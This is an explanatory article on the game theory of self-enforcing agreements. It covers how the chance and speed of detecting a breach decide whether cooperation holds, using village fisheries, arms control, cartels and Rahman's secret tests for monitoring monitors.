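# Cooperation when cheating is hard to detect: self-enforcing agreements and the detection they need

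## What makes an agreement self-enforcing, and a breach undetectable?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because keeping it serves that party better than breaking it. No court, police force or other outside body makes anyone comply. Arms control treaties are largely of this kind, since no authority stands above the states that sign them. So are price-fixing cartels, whose members can hardly sue one another over an illegal deal, and many loans between neighbours. Most of the theory comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of it depends on whether the other parties would notice a breach.

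In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) has each party decide alone whether to continue the relationship or stop. A party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing (what those future gains are worth today, with later ones counting for less). In a 1987 book chapter of the same title, Telser adds that the injured party's only remedy for a violation is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation. Nobody else rules on whether a violation took place, whether it was deliberate, or what damages are due. Under this theory, a party thinking of cheating therefore weighs the gain against the future benefits it would lose if the other side found out, and it loses none of those benefits if the violation is never discovered.

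### One round, and then many

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two villages share a lake and agree to limit their catch. Each can comply or breach. The payoffs below use the notation of Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), with the row village's payoff first.

| | Other village complies | Other village breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Village complies** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1 + g |
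| **Village breaches** | 1 + g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

The temptation, g, is the extra payoff from breaching while the other village complies, and ℓ is what a village loses by complying alone. Both are positive. Wolitzky also assumes that g is less than 1 + ℓ, so the villages can't both do better by taking turns cheating each other than by always complying.

If the villages meet only once, both breach. A village that expects the other to comply gets 1 + g by breaching and 1 by complying. A village that expects the other to breach gets 0 by breaching and −ℓ by complying. Breaching is better either way, so both get 0 when both could have had 1. Promising beforehand to comply doesn't change these payoffs. Mutual breach is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

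Repetition changes this, because a breach today can now reduce a party's payoffs in later rounds. How much weight that loss carries today depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a party puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 counts as δ if it comes next round, δ² if it comes the round after, and so on. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the risk that the relationship will end. A village that cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 10% chance that the lake dries up first, has a δ of 0.9. The agreement also depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. If both villages knew, both would breach in that round. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they would breach then too, and so on back to the first round.

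Now suppose that each village sees exactly what the other did at the end of every round, and that both follow a strategy called the grim trigger: comply as long as everyone has always complied, and after any breach, breach forever. A village that keeps complying gets

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A village that breaches gets 1 + g in this round and 0 in every later one. Complying is at least as good when

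1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At that value, complying and breaching are both worth 2, so a village is indifferent. At δ = 0.4, complying is worth only about 1.67 while breaching is still worth 2, so the agreement collapses. At δ = 0.9, complying is worth 10, far more than breaching. Villages must be more patient when the temptation is bigger, and with g = 4 the threshold rises to 0.8.

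The threat behind the grim trigger is credible, at least in theory. Once each village expects the other to breach forever, breaching is its own best choice (0 beats −ℓ), so neither loses anything by carrying out the punishment. The folk theorem generalises this result. In the version for perfect observation that Wolitzky reviews, it holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Patience does not guarantee cooperation, however, because permanent mutual breach is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

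The threshold does not depend on ℓ, the loss to a village that complies alone, because the derivation assumes that each village is certain the other will comply and so never expects to bear that loss.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium is not enough

The certainty could come from the parties talking and settling on the good equilibrium, which they then have no reason to depart from. Game theorists often use "self-enforcing" in this sense. Van Damme (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate when somebody recommends it to them. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, thought this condition necessary but too weak, because several players can sometimes profit by deviating together.

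In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann doubted that equilibria are self-enforcing even with two players, though MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit his 1974 work with the insight that equilibria can be viewed as self-enforcing agreements. He considered a game with a safe move and a cooperative move. If both players cooperate, each gets 9. If both play safe, each gets 7. If one plays safe while the other cooperates, the safe player gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual safe play are both equilibria, and cooperation is better for both players. But a player needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk.

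Suppose the players meet first and each promises to cooperate. A player who means it wants the other to cooperate, but so does a player who secretly intends to play safe, who gets 8 instead of 7 if the other cooperates. Both would make the same promise, so hearing it doesn't help a player predict what the other will do, and a player who was nervous before the meeting should be just as nervous after it.

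The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if each village picks one of two strategies, the grim trigger or breaching in every round. With g and ℓ both at 1 and δ at 0.9, two villages on the grim trigger get 10 each, and two permanent cheaters get 0. If a cheater faces a village on the grim trigger, the cheater gets 2 and the other village gets −1. A village that plans to cheat therefore does much better if the other trusts it, so it will promise to cooperate.

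The economist Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they send the message first. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this in Barcelona with payoffs like Aumann's. When one player sent a written message before either had chosen a move, a promise to cooperate led to mutual cooperation in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, the rate was between 13% and 21%, depending on the payoffs. When senders had to fix their move before writing the message, behaviour was much closer to Aumann's prediction.

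*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reported less encouraging results. Half of its 160 subjects in Manchester played without communicating, and the other half exchanged announcements before choosing. When both players had promised to cooperate, more than 96% of choices kept the promise in a game where a player intending to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other. In a game with Aumann's structure, fewer than half did. Talk can therefore help even where Aumann's argument implies it should have no effect, but how much it helps seems to depend on details of the set-up that nobody has fully worked out. It does very little in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. When Charness ran one as a control, 79% of messages promised cooperation, but only 10% of choices were cooperative.

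### What counts as undetectable

If promises are weak evidence, the parties have to rely on what they can observe. Game theorists call anything a party observes a signal, and describe monitoring by the probability of each signal given what everyone did. A breach is undetectable when, for every signal y that the other parties might observe,

probability of y after the breach = probability of y under compliance.

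This is a slightly simplified version of the definition in Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010). The definition is strict because it requires the probabilities to match exactly. When they do, collecting more data or using better statistics doesn't help, because even a thousand rounds of data look statistically the same whether or not anyone has cheated.

An undetectable breach is easy to confuse with a much weaker condition, "no observable deviations." *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) uses this phrase for monitoring in which every signal can occur whatever the players do. No single signal then proves a breach, but the frequencies of the signals may still reveal cheating. Suppose a water test raises an alarm in 10% of honest seasons and 30% of dishonest ones. One alarm doesn't prove cheating, but thirty alarms in a hundred seasons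 would be very hard to explain innocently. The test would be worthless only if the alarm rate were 10% in both cases.

Whether a breach is detectable can also depend on what others do. Rahman describes a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. When Robinson monitors, a good signal appears if Friday works and a bad one if Friday shirks. When Robinson rests, good and bad signals are equally likely whatever Friday does, so shirking is detectable only when Robinson monitors. Rahman then lets Friday play solitaire instead, which produces the good signal under monitoring just as work does, so Robinson can never distinguish solitaire from work.

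A party can also detect cheating from its own payoff. In the table above, a complying village that receives −ℓ instead of the expected 1 knows without an inspector that the other has cheated. Real catches vary with the weather, so a single bad season is ambiguous, but a neighbour's overfishing still lowers the average catch, and a long enough record would show it. For a breach to be strictly undetectable, it must also leave the probabilities of the victim's visible payoffs unchanged. The harm must be hidden from the victim or arrive too late for the victim to respond. A secret weapons stockpile is a plausible case, because it may cause the rival state no measurable harm until a war starts. Most shared fisheries do not meet this condition, and neither do many other agreements in which people casually describe cheating as undetectable.

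### Milder problems with detection

Most breaches in practice are hard to detect but not undetectable. For example, the parties may catch a breach only some of the time. If a warden has a 20% chance of catching a poaching boat in any given season, a village that poaches for one season will probably get away with it, but one that poaches for ten seasons has only about an 11% chance of never being caught. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) makes the more general point that a single deviation may be hard to detect, but repeated deviations may make it possible to identify the culprit.

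Sometimes a breach shows only in the accumulated record. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to randomise their actions in fixed proportions and who see one another's actions but not the odds behind them. Say the villages have agreed to toss a coin each night to decide which shore to fish. One night on the better shore is consistent with an honest coin, but twenty in a row would happen honestly only about once in a million times. The players keep testing whether the record fits the agreement, and switch permanently to punishment once the evidence against it is strong enough. Capitaine and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes this way, provided they may disregard rare runs of luck.

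Delay is a separate problem from uncertainty. A spring fish count may reveal last summer's poaching with certainty, but by then the cheater has already benefited from the extra catch, and a later punishment deters less because people give less weight to future losses.

With three or more villages on the lake, the honest ones may know that somebody has overfished without knowing who. With only two, the honest village knows that it was not the culprit, though an onlooker may not. Wolitzky gives pollution in a common water source as an example of a signal that combines the effects of everyone's conduct, and distinguishes two requirements on monitoring. A deviation must change the signals, and deviations by different players must change them in different ways. *Identifying the Deviator* (2022) treats the second requirement as a contest in which an adversary chooses a player and a deviation for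 that player, and a statistician must identify the player from the resulting record alone.

Finally, a party may know that the other cheated but be unable to prove it to a court. This is a serious problem for ordinary contracts but matters little here, because a party to a self-enforcing agreement never meant to go to court. It needs only enough evidence to convince itself to walk away. MacLeod and Malcomson analyse employment this way, as a repeated game in which a firm and an employee rely partly on an implicit contract that has to be self-enforcing. Lack of proof becomes a problem when punishment depends on outsiders who did not see what happened.

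### Breaking an agreement for gain and out of fear

A party commits an offensive breach when it cheats for gain, expecting the other to comply. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf uses the term in *The Invisible Foole* (2009), taking it from Gregory Kavka's earlier work. Hobbes's Foole, the sceptic about keeping covenants in *Leviathan*, recommends this kind of breach. A party commits a defensive breach when it cheats because it fears the other is already cheating or soon will be. In the table, the offensive motive is the step from 1 up to 1 + g, and the defensive motive is the step from −ℓ up to 0. So ℓ affects the motive for defensive breach, even though it does not appear in the grim-trigger threshold.

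Telser opens the 1987 chapter with a passage from Machiavelli's *The Prince* that combines the two motives. Machiavelli advises that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so would be against the ruler's interest, and he justifies this by saying that other men are bad and would not keep faith either. The term "prudent defection" likewise means any breach, offensive or defensive, that is in a party's own interest given what that party believes and what the others can detect.

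Offensive and defensive breaches can look identical from the outside, and a neighbour who finds the nets out at night can't tell which kind it is. But they depend on detection in different ways. The chance that its own cheating will go unseen tempts a party to breach offensively, while a defensive breach comes from being unable to see the other side's cheating. A state with no wish to cheat can still build the weapon it promised not to build, because it cannot tell whether its rival is building one.

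## Can an agreement hold if a breach leaves no trace?

An agreement cannot hold if a breach leaves no trace and benefits the party that commits it. Suppose two rival states, East and West, agree not to stockpile a weapon, and a secret stockpile changes nothing that the other state can observe. If both are purely self-interested, each will build one whenever it gains anything by doing so, however patient it is and whatever the other has threatened.

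### Why patience and penalties do not help

A strategy for West is a rule for choosing its next action, possibly at random, based on everything it has observed so far. The rule can be a grim trigger or something more forgiving, but it can depend only on what West has observed.

Take any round in which the agreement requires East to comply. East can comply and carry on as planned, or it can breach now and, from the next round on, behave exactly as if it had complied. An undetectable breach leaves every signal that West might receive just as likely as before, so West's next action has the same probabilities either way. East is also behaving as if nothing had happened, so the next round's signals have the same probabilities too, and so does West's action after that. The same reasoning applies to every later round. East's expected payoff from the next round on is therefore the same number, V,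 in both cases:

comply now: 1 + δV

breach now: 1 + g + δV

Breaching gets East g more than complying, whatever δ and V are. If g = 1 and East expects full cooperation afterwards, complying is worth 10 and breaching 11 when δ is 0.9, and 100 and 101 when δ is 0.99. Patience doesn't help, because East faces no more punishment after breaching than after complying. West is in the same position, and both can work this out before they sign, so neither has any reason to expect the other to comply.

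A heavier penalty fails for the same reason. Its deterrent effect on East is its size multiplied by how much a breach raises its probability, and that increase is zero. Often the penalty never comes. But suppose West's alarm goes off 10% of the time whatever East does, and each alarm costs East a million dollars. East then loses an average of $100,000 a round whether it cheats or not, and doubling the fine doubles that loss without giving East any more reason to comply. A penalty can deter cheating if a breach makes it even slightly more likely. If a breach adds one chance in a thousand of a $10,000 fine, the expected loss is $10, which deters any breach worth less than that. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which Rahman discusses, large penalties make up for rare detection in this way. False alarms limit how far they can do so.

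The proof covers any lies a party needs to tell to hide its breach. If the agreement requires East to file reports, East can breach it undetectably only if it can also file false reports that look just like honest ones. But the proof doesn't cover parties who would keep a promise for its own sake, or whose character others can recognise.

### Agreements in which hidden breaches do not pay

The proof works only if g is positive. Rahman gives a general version for an organisation that can reward and fine its members, in which some scheme of payments can enforce an outcome if and only if no undetectable deviation from that outcome is profitable. An agreement can therefore include terms that nobody can check, as long as nobody wants to break them.

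Coordination games are the easy case, because an agreement can hold without punishment and even if nobody could detect a breach. Suppose two radio operators agree to use channel 6 at midnight. Contact is worth 1 to each and anything else is worth 0, so an operator who expects the other on channel 6 loses 1 by choosing another channel. Each operator must still expect the other to use channel 6, and Aumann's example showed that such an expectation is not automatic when complying is risky.

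Sometimes the parties can choose which game to play. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) had groups of five vote between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Every player started each round with 5 points and could contribute or not. In the dilemma, a contributor lost 5 points and every group member, including the contributor, gained 2, so contributing always left a player 3 points worse off than not contributing. In one version of the coordination game, a contributor lost 7 points, and only contributors gained the 2 points from each contribution. If k others contributed, a contributor ended with 2k points and a non-contributor with 5, so contributing was better if at least three others did. If all five contributed, each ended with 8 points, and a player who secretly stopped would drop to 5.

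Barrett and Dannenberg have international agreements in mind. A limit on emissions doesn't change the dilemma, but a technology standard can turn it into a coordination game if each country gains more from the technology as more countries use it. A country that stays out then misses the benefit whether or not anyone notices. In the experiment, every group that chose the coordination game reached full contribution. Only half the groups moved away from the dilemma, where full cooperation would have paid 10 instead of the coordination game's 8, although those that moved did better. The groups that stayed had been cooperating relatively well, which seems to have persuaded them that they had chosen correctly. The experiment shows that people can coordinate on full contribution, but all contributions were public, so the claim that staying out doesn't pay even when nobody notices rests on the payoffs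 alone.

Another way to redesign an agreement is to limit something visible instead of something hidden. If the villages on the lake can't see each other's night-time catches, they can agree to limit the number of boats in each harbour. This helps only if having fewer boats limits the catch, since a village with few boats could still fish all night.

Oil tankers are the best-documented case. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes how, until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its tanks with sea water as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo stuck to the tank walls, some 400 tons on an average tanker, and captains dumped the oily water before reaching port. The MARPOL treaty limited these discharges in several ways, including capping each voyage's total at 1/15,000 of the tanker's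 cargo capacity. Discharges at sea were hard to see, but not impossible to detect. Aircraft and naval patrols looked for them, and an inspector at an oil-exporting port could infer a violation if a tanker arrived with clean tanks.

The same treaty also required newer tankers to have separate tanks for ballast, so that ballast water never touched the oil, and to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. Any port could check for this equipment, and a state could detain a ship that lacked it. Shipping states objected to the expense. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful operation without them could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil.

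Even so, Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found dramatically higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, although both applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. Mitchell attributes the difference partly to visibility, but also to stronger sanctions and lower costs for the governments doing the enforcing. Mitchell also credits the equipment with preventing violations instead of merely deterring them, since a captain with clean ballast water has much less oily water to dump.

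### Who checks the person who checks?

When the parties can't redesign the terms, they can pay someone to watch for breaches. Suppose the two villages hire a warden to watch for poachers at night. If the agreement works, nobody poaches, so a warden who stays in bed and reports "all clear" every morning is always right. Nobody can detect the warden's idleness, and by the proof above a self-interested warden stays in bed. Poaching then becomes undetectable too, and the villages start to poach. So full compliance can't last if it depends on a warden who has to make an effort.

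Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) is about this problem. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will report that. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count either.

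In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which answer earns his wage until he counts the money. Similar tests are common in practice. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on the screens of baggage scanners. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images whose quality is already known into workers' tasks.

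### A worked example

In Rahman's main model, an owner employs Friday, the worker, and Robinson, the monitor. Effort costs each of them $1, and only Robinson sees what his monitoring finds. The owner would like Friday to work and Robinson to rest, because monitoring produces nothing in itself. Friday shirks if Robinson never monitors, so the owner can't achieve exactly that outcome, but can get close to it with secret instructions.

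Suppose that each day, with probability 0.2, the owner privately tells Robinson to monitor. Separately, with probability 0.9, the owner tells Friday to work, and otherwise tells him to shirk. The owner pays only on monitoring days. Friday gets $5 if he was told to work and Robinson reports that he did. Robinson gets $1.11 for reporting work when Friday was told to work, and $10 for reporting shirking when Friday was told to shirk.

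If Robinson monitors when told to, his report always matches Friday's instruction, and he earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = $2 on average. If he rests, he saves $1 of effort but has to guess. Always reporting work earns him 0.9 × 1.11 = $1, and always reporting shirking earns him 0.1 × 10 = $1, so with the saved effort he again ends up with $2. Friday, when told to work, has a 0.2 chance of earning $5, which is worth $1 and exactly covers his effort. Both are therefore just willing to obey. If the owner raises every payment by 10%, both strictly prefer to obey, because Robinson gets $2.20 from monitoring and $2.10 from resting, and Friday gets $1.10 on average for $1 of effort.

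The owner can then make both monitoring and deliberate shirking less frequent, as long as the payments rise to match. The table uses the break-even payments.

| Chance Robinson is told to monitor | Chance Friday is told to work | Days when Friday works and Robinson rests | Friday's pay for confirmed work | Robinson's pay for correctly reporting shirking | Average daily wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
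| 0.20 | 0.90 | 72% | $5 | $10 | $1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | $20 | $20 | $1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 98% | $100 | $100 | $1.01 |

Rahman calls an outcome virtually enforceable if there are enforceable outcomes arbitrarily close to it, even if it can't be enforced itself. The share of days in the third column can approach 100% but never reach it, because at 100% nobody would be monitoring and there would be no way to test Robinson. As the share rises towards 100%, the average wage bill stays low but the individual payments grow without limit. If the owner can't pay more than $20 at a time, this contract can't go beyond the middle row.

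### What has to be detectable

The scheme works because different tests catch different ways of cheating. If Bob never counts the till and always reports that it is fine, Ann catches him on the nights when she took money. If he always reports a mismatch, she catches him on the nights when she took none. In an early version of his paper, Rahman compares this to a game of hide and seek in which the seeker moves second, as if Ann could choose her test after Bob had chosen how to cheat.

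Secrecy matters because Robinson could fake the overall record. He could rest, report work on a random nine in ten monitoring days, and produce the same frequencies as honest monitoring, so an owner who looked only at the reports couldn't tell the difference. But without knowing the instructions, he can't match them day by day. His random reports would agree with them only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 100% for real monitoring.

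Virtual enforcement therefore requires much less than constant surveillance. Every profitable deviation from the desired outcome must be detectable under some behaviour by the others, even if they behave that way only rarely. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the proof concerns breaches that are undetectable given what the others actually do, and a secret test occasionally changes what they do.

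It also stops the regress of monitors watching monitors. Suppose Robinson can deviate from monitoring in a way that no test could reveal. By definition, this deviation produces the same reports as monitoring, whatever Friday does. It must therefore catch Friday's shirking just as well, so the owner can let Robinson do it. If that behaviour has its own undetectable and profitable deviation, the same argument applies, and because the number of possible actions is finite, the chain must end. Rahman concludes that secret tests deal with the monitor's detectable deviations and that the undetectable ones are not a problem.

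The condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. In one variant, Friday can play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson. Rahman sets the payoffs so that Friday prefers solitaire to work only while Robinson is monitoring. When Robinson rests, the only profitable deviations involve shirking, which monitoring can detect. But once the owner introduces monitoring to deter shirking, Friday switches to solitaire and nothing can deter him. The full condition therefore adds that payments of some fixed maximum size must be enough to deter every profitable deviation, and that whoever monitors must be willing to do so.

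### Secret tests without a paymaster

Parties to a self-enforcing agreement have no owner to pay them wages, as Robinson and Friday do. *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) applies the idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where better or worse treatment in later rounds replaces money. Both villages see a noisy public signal, such as a fish count, which depends on how many of them complied. A mediator privately tells each village what to do each round, usually to comply but occasionally to overfish, and publishes the instructions after the count.

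In the simplest case, counts tend to be better when more villages comply. If both villages had the same instruction, nothing further happens. If one was told to comply and the other to overfish, a good count improves the future terms of the village told to comply, at the other's expense, and a bad count worsens them. A village told to comply doesn't know whether the other was told to overfish. If it overfishes anyway, it makes a bad count more likely and risks its own future share. With g and ℓ both at 1 and a 5% chance of an instruction to overfish, each village averages 0.95 a round instead of 1. The more patient the villages are, the rarer these instructions can be.

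Rahman proves that sufficiently patient players in this model can get arbitrarily close to full cooperation unless breaches are completely undetectable, meaning that the signal behaves the same way whether two villages comply, only one does, or neither does. This result depends heavily on the mediator.

### Trust, secrecy and deliberate misbehaviour

The mediator must have no stake in the answers. If Robinson were the owner, he would have to pay Friday himself, and once Friday had done the work Robinson would gain nothing by verifying it. If Friday were the owner, he would be setting trick questions about his own behaviour, and could avoid paying Robinson by ignoring his own secret instruction. Rahman notes that a machine could mediate in principle. The parties can sometimes manage without a mediator by randomising for themselves and declaring what they did, but then each has to be exactly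 indifferent between the options, and a small change in payoffs can break that indifference.

The instructions also have to stay secret. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked for, Robinson can report correctly without checking, and Friday can shirk and still get paid. Rahman points out that Robinson might not believe Friday, and that a different payment scheme can remove Friday's reason to tell the truth. But no scheme with only these two employees can stop Robinson from paying Friday for the information. With a second worker, the owner can design payments that resist collusion by setting the two workers' interests against each other.

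Even without collusion, everyone may ignore the instructions because they expect everyone else to. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies a related weakness in teams whose members check one another's work. An engineer who expects her reviewer to be idle may as well be idle too. Among contracts under which effort is the only outcome rational people could reach, the cheapest form a chain. The team leader checks the person whose work is closest to the leader's expertise, that person's reports help to check the next, and nobody's pay depends on reports from further down. This costs more than mutual checking and pushes the team towards familiar work that is easier to check. The leader can reduce the problem by keeping assignments secret. The leader usually spreads people across different kinds of work, but occasionally gives two of them closely related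 tasks and large bonuses for reports that agree. Everyone works because nobody can rule out being in one of those pairs.

Finally, somebody has to misbehave on purpose. In Friday's case, this means occasionally losing a day's work, though Rahman suggests avoiding even that by having Friday do something harmless that Robinson can observe, such as changing the colour of his socks. A treaty could similarly use decoys that inspectors can't tell from real breaches without doing their job. If only a real breach will work, the parties have to leave some apparent cheating unpunished. Rahman thinks this may explain why some price-fixing cartels seem to tolerate members who steal business from one another, which defendants' lawyers often cite as proof that the cartel wasn't working.

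## How likely and how fast must detection be for each party?

A party risks nothing by cheating if the breach leaves no trace. But an agreement can still hold when the other side catches only some breaches, or catches them late, as long as the cheater would lose enough if caught. The two-village model gives exact figures for how often and how soon the other side must catch a breach.

### How often must the other side catch a breach?

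Suppose each village notices the other's breach with probability p in the round when it happens, and breaches forever once it notices. Suppose also that there are no false alarms, so neither village punishes the other without a breach. A village that breaches once and then goes back to complying gets 1 + g in this round. With probability 1 − p the other village doesn't notice, and cooperation continues from the next round on, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today.

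comply: 1 + δ/(1 − δ)

breach once: 1 + g + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when

p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which rearranges to p ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 today, so a one-in-nine chance of losing it offsets a gain of 1. The detection threshold is therefore about 11%, and a village has no reason to cheat even if it expects eight out of nine breaches to go undetected. When detection is certain (p = 1), the condition reduces to the grim-trigger threshold, δ ≥ g/(1 + g). If the formula gives a threshold above 1 for a village, even perfect monitoring can't deter it.

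A village might instead plan to cheat until the other one notices. Call the value of this plan W. It pays 1 + g now, and with probability 1 − p the village is in the same position next round, so W = 1 + g + δ(1 − p)W. Solving for W gives

W = (1 + g)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

This is at most 1/(1 − δ), the value of complying forever, when p ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ, the same threshold as before. A village that has cheated unnoticed faces the same choice with the same odds, so if the first breach isn't worth the risk, later ones aren't either. The table shows this for g = 1 and δ = 0.9.

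| Chance of detection per round | Always comply | Breach once | Breach until caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10.55 | 13.79 |
| 11.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 9.20 | 7.14 |

The two thresholds are equal only because the odds of detection stay the same from round to round. If breaches leave a growing record, as in the villages' coin-tossing agreement, long-running cheating is riskier than the formula implies.

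A detection probability also means little without a unit of time. If δ is 0.9 a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.991, and the threshold falls from 11% a year to about 0.9% a month. As the rounds get shorter, the required rate of detection approaches g times the party's discount rate, here about 10.5% a year. Checking twelve times as often therefore makes almost no difference if each check is a twelfth as likely to find a breach.

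Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, gives a more general result, derived with Takuo Sugaya, that also covers noisy evidence. They measure how much a breach changes the odds of the signals and divide this by 1 − δ. Cooperation is impossible if this ratio is small enough and possible, at least with public signals, if it is large enough. More patience can therefore make up for weaker evidence, as long as there is some.

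### Parties with different thresholds

Real parties rarely have the same temptation or the same patience. Suppose party A has g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and party B has g = 2 and δ = 0.8.

A's threshold: 0.5 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 5.6%

B's threshold: 2 × 0.2/0.8 = 50%

B gains four times as much as A from a breach, and future cooperation is worth only 4 to B today, compared with 9 to A. A must therefore catch half of B's breaches, while B must catch only about one in eighteen of A's.

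Suppose both parties use the same kind of satellite, which catches 30% of breaches. That is more than enough to deter A but not enough to deter B. Giving B a better satellite would not help, because B's satellite watches A, who is already deterred. A high average detection rate is not enough either. If B catches 90% of A's breaches and A catches 40% of B's, the average is 65%, which is above both thresholds, yet B still cheats. The agreement holds only if each party is caught often enough to deter it, given its own temptation and patience. B has a reason to make itself easier to watch, because a working agreement is worth 5 to B and a failed one is worth nothing.

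In cartels, such differences can come from unequal market shares. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), models firms that sell the same product at the same cost. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market until the others respond. If its agreed share is s, cheating gains it the remaining 1 − s of the market, which is worth (1 − s)/s times its normal profit. With δ at 0.9, a firm with 80% of the market has a temptation of 0.25 and a threshold of just under 3%. Its rival with 20% has a temptation of 4 and a threshold of 44%. The large firm therefore has to be about sixteen times as likely to catch the small firm's price cuts as the small firm is to catch the large one's. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares alone, since unequal shares usually reflect differences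 in costs or products, which themselves affect collusion.

Adding members has a similar effect. With n equal firms, each has a temptation of n − 1. At the same discount factor, two firms need to catch 11% of price cuts, five need to catch 44%, and ten need to catch all of them. With eleven, the cartel can't hold even if its members catch every price cut.

A party's threshold can also change over time. When demand is temporarily 50% above average, undercutting brings in 50% more, while the future profits at risk are the same as usual. For two equal firms, the threshold rises from 11% to about 17%. Monitoring that deters cheating in an average year may therefore not deter it in a boom.

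### Detection that comes late

Now suppose that the other village always discovers a breach but can't respond until L rounds after it began. The cheat gets 1 + g for L rounds and 0 from then on, which is worth (1 + g)(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, the left side must be at least 0.5. It is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so six rounds is the longest tolerable delay. Cheating is worth about 9.4 with a six-round delay and about 10.4 with a seven-round delay, compared with 10 for complying.

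The table gives both thresholds for a party with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Temptation (g) | Lowest chance of detection per round, if detection is immediate | Longest delay, if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 10 rounds |
| 1 | 11.1% | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 22.2% | 3 rounds |
| 4 | 44.4% | 2 rounds |
| 9 | 100% | 1 round |

Party A would still comply if B took ten rounds to respond to cheating, but Party B, whose discount factor is 0.8, would comply only if A responded in the next round.

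When the response to a breach is delayed, a village gains more by cheating repeatedly than by cheating once. After one breach that is sure to be detected, the agreement will end anyway, so further breaches before the response bring no further penalty. Because the village can cheat throughout the delay, it is deterred only if the delay is at most six rounds. If it could breach only once, a delay of up to 21 rounds would still deter it.

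Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition for two firms that set their prices for several periods at a time, so that a cheat profits until its rival can next change its price. They note that detailed market data may not help a cartel much if it is published long after the sales. Buyers can exploit such delays by ordering in bulk, as the US government has done with vaccines to undermine collusion. Bulk orders make each auction more valuable to win and postpone the next chance to retaliate.

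A random delay in detection deters cheating better than a fixed delay with the same average. When g = 1 and δ = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance each round that the other village catches a cheat is just enough to deter cheating. Detection then takes nine rounds on average, but certain detection after exactly nine rounds would not be enough. Random detection sometimes comes after only a round or two, when the cheat still has most of its future to lose, and these early catches more than make up for the very late ones.

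Capitaine and colleagues study statistical tests with a similar patience condition, in which the exponent on δ is the longest expected time to detect a significant deviation. A more powerful test shortens that time, so less patient players can cooperate. Capitaine and colleagues give the example of the Athlete Biological Passport, which anti-doping authorities use to compare changes in an athlete's blood and other markers with natural variation.

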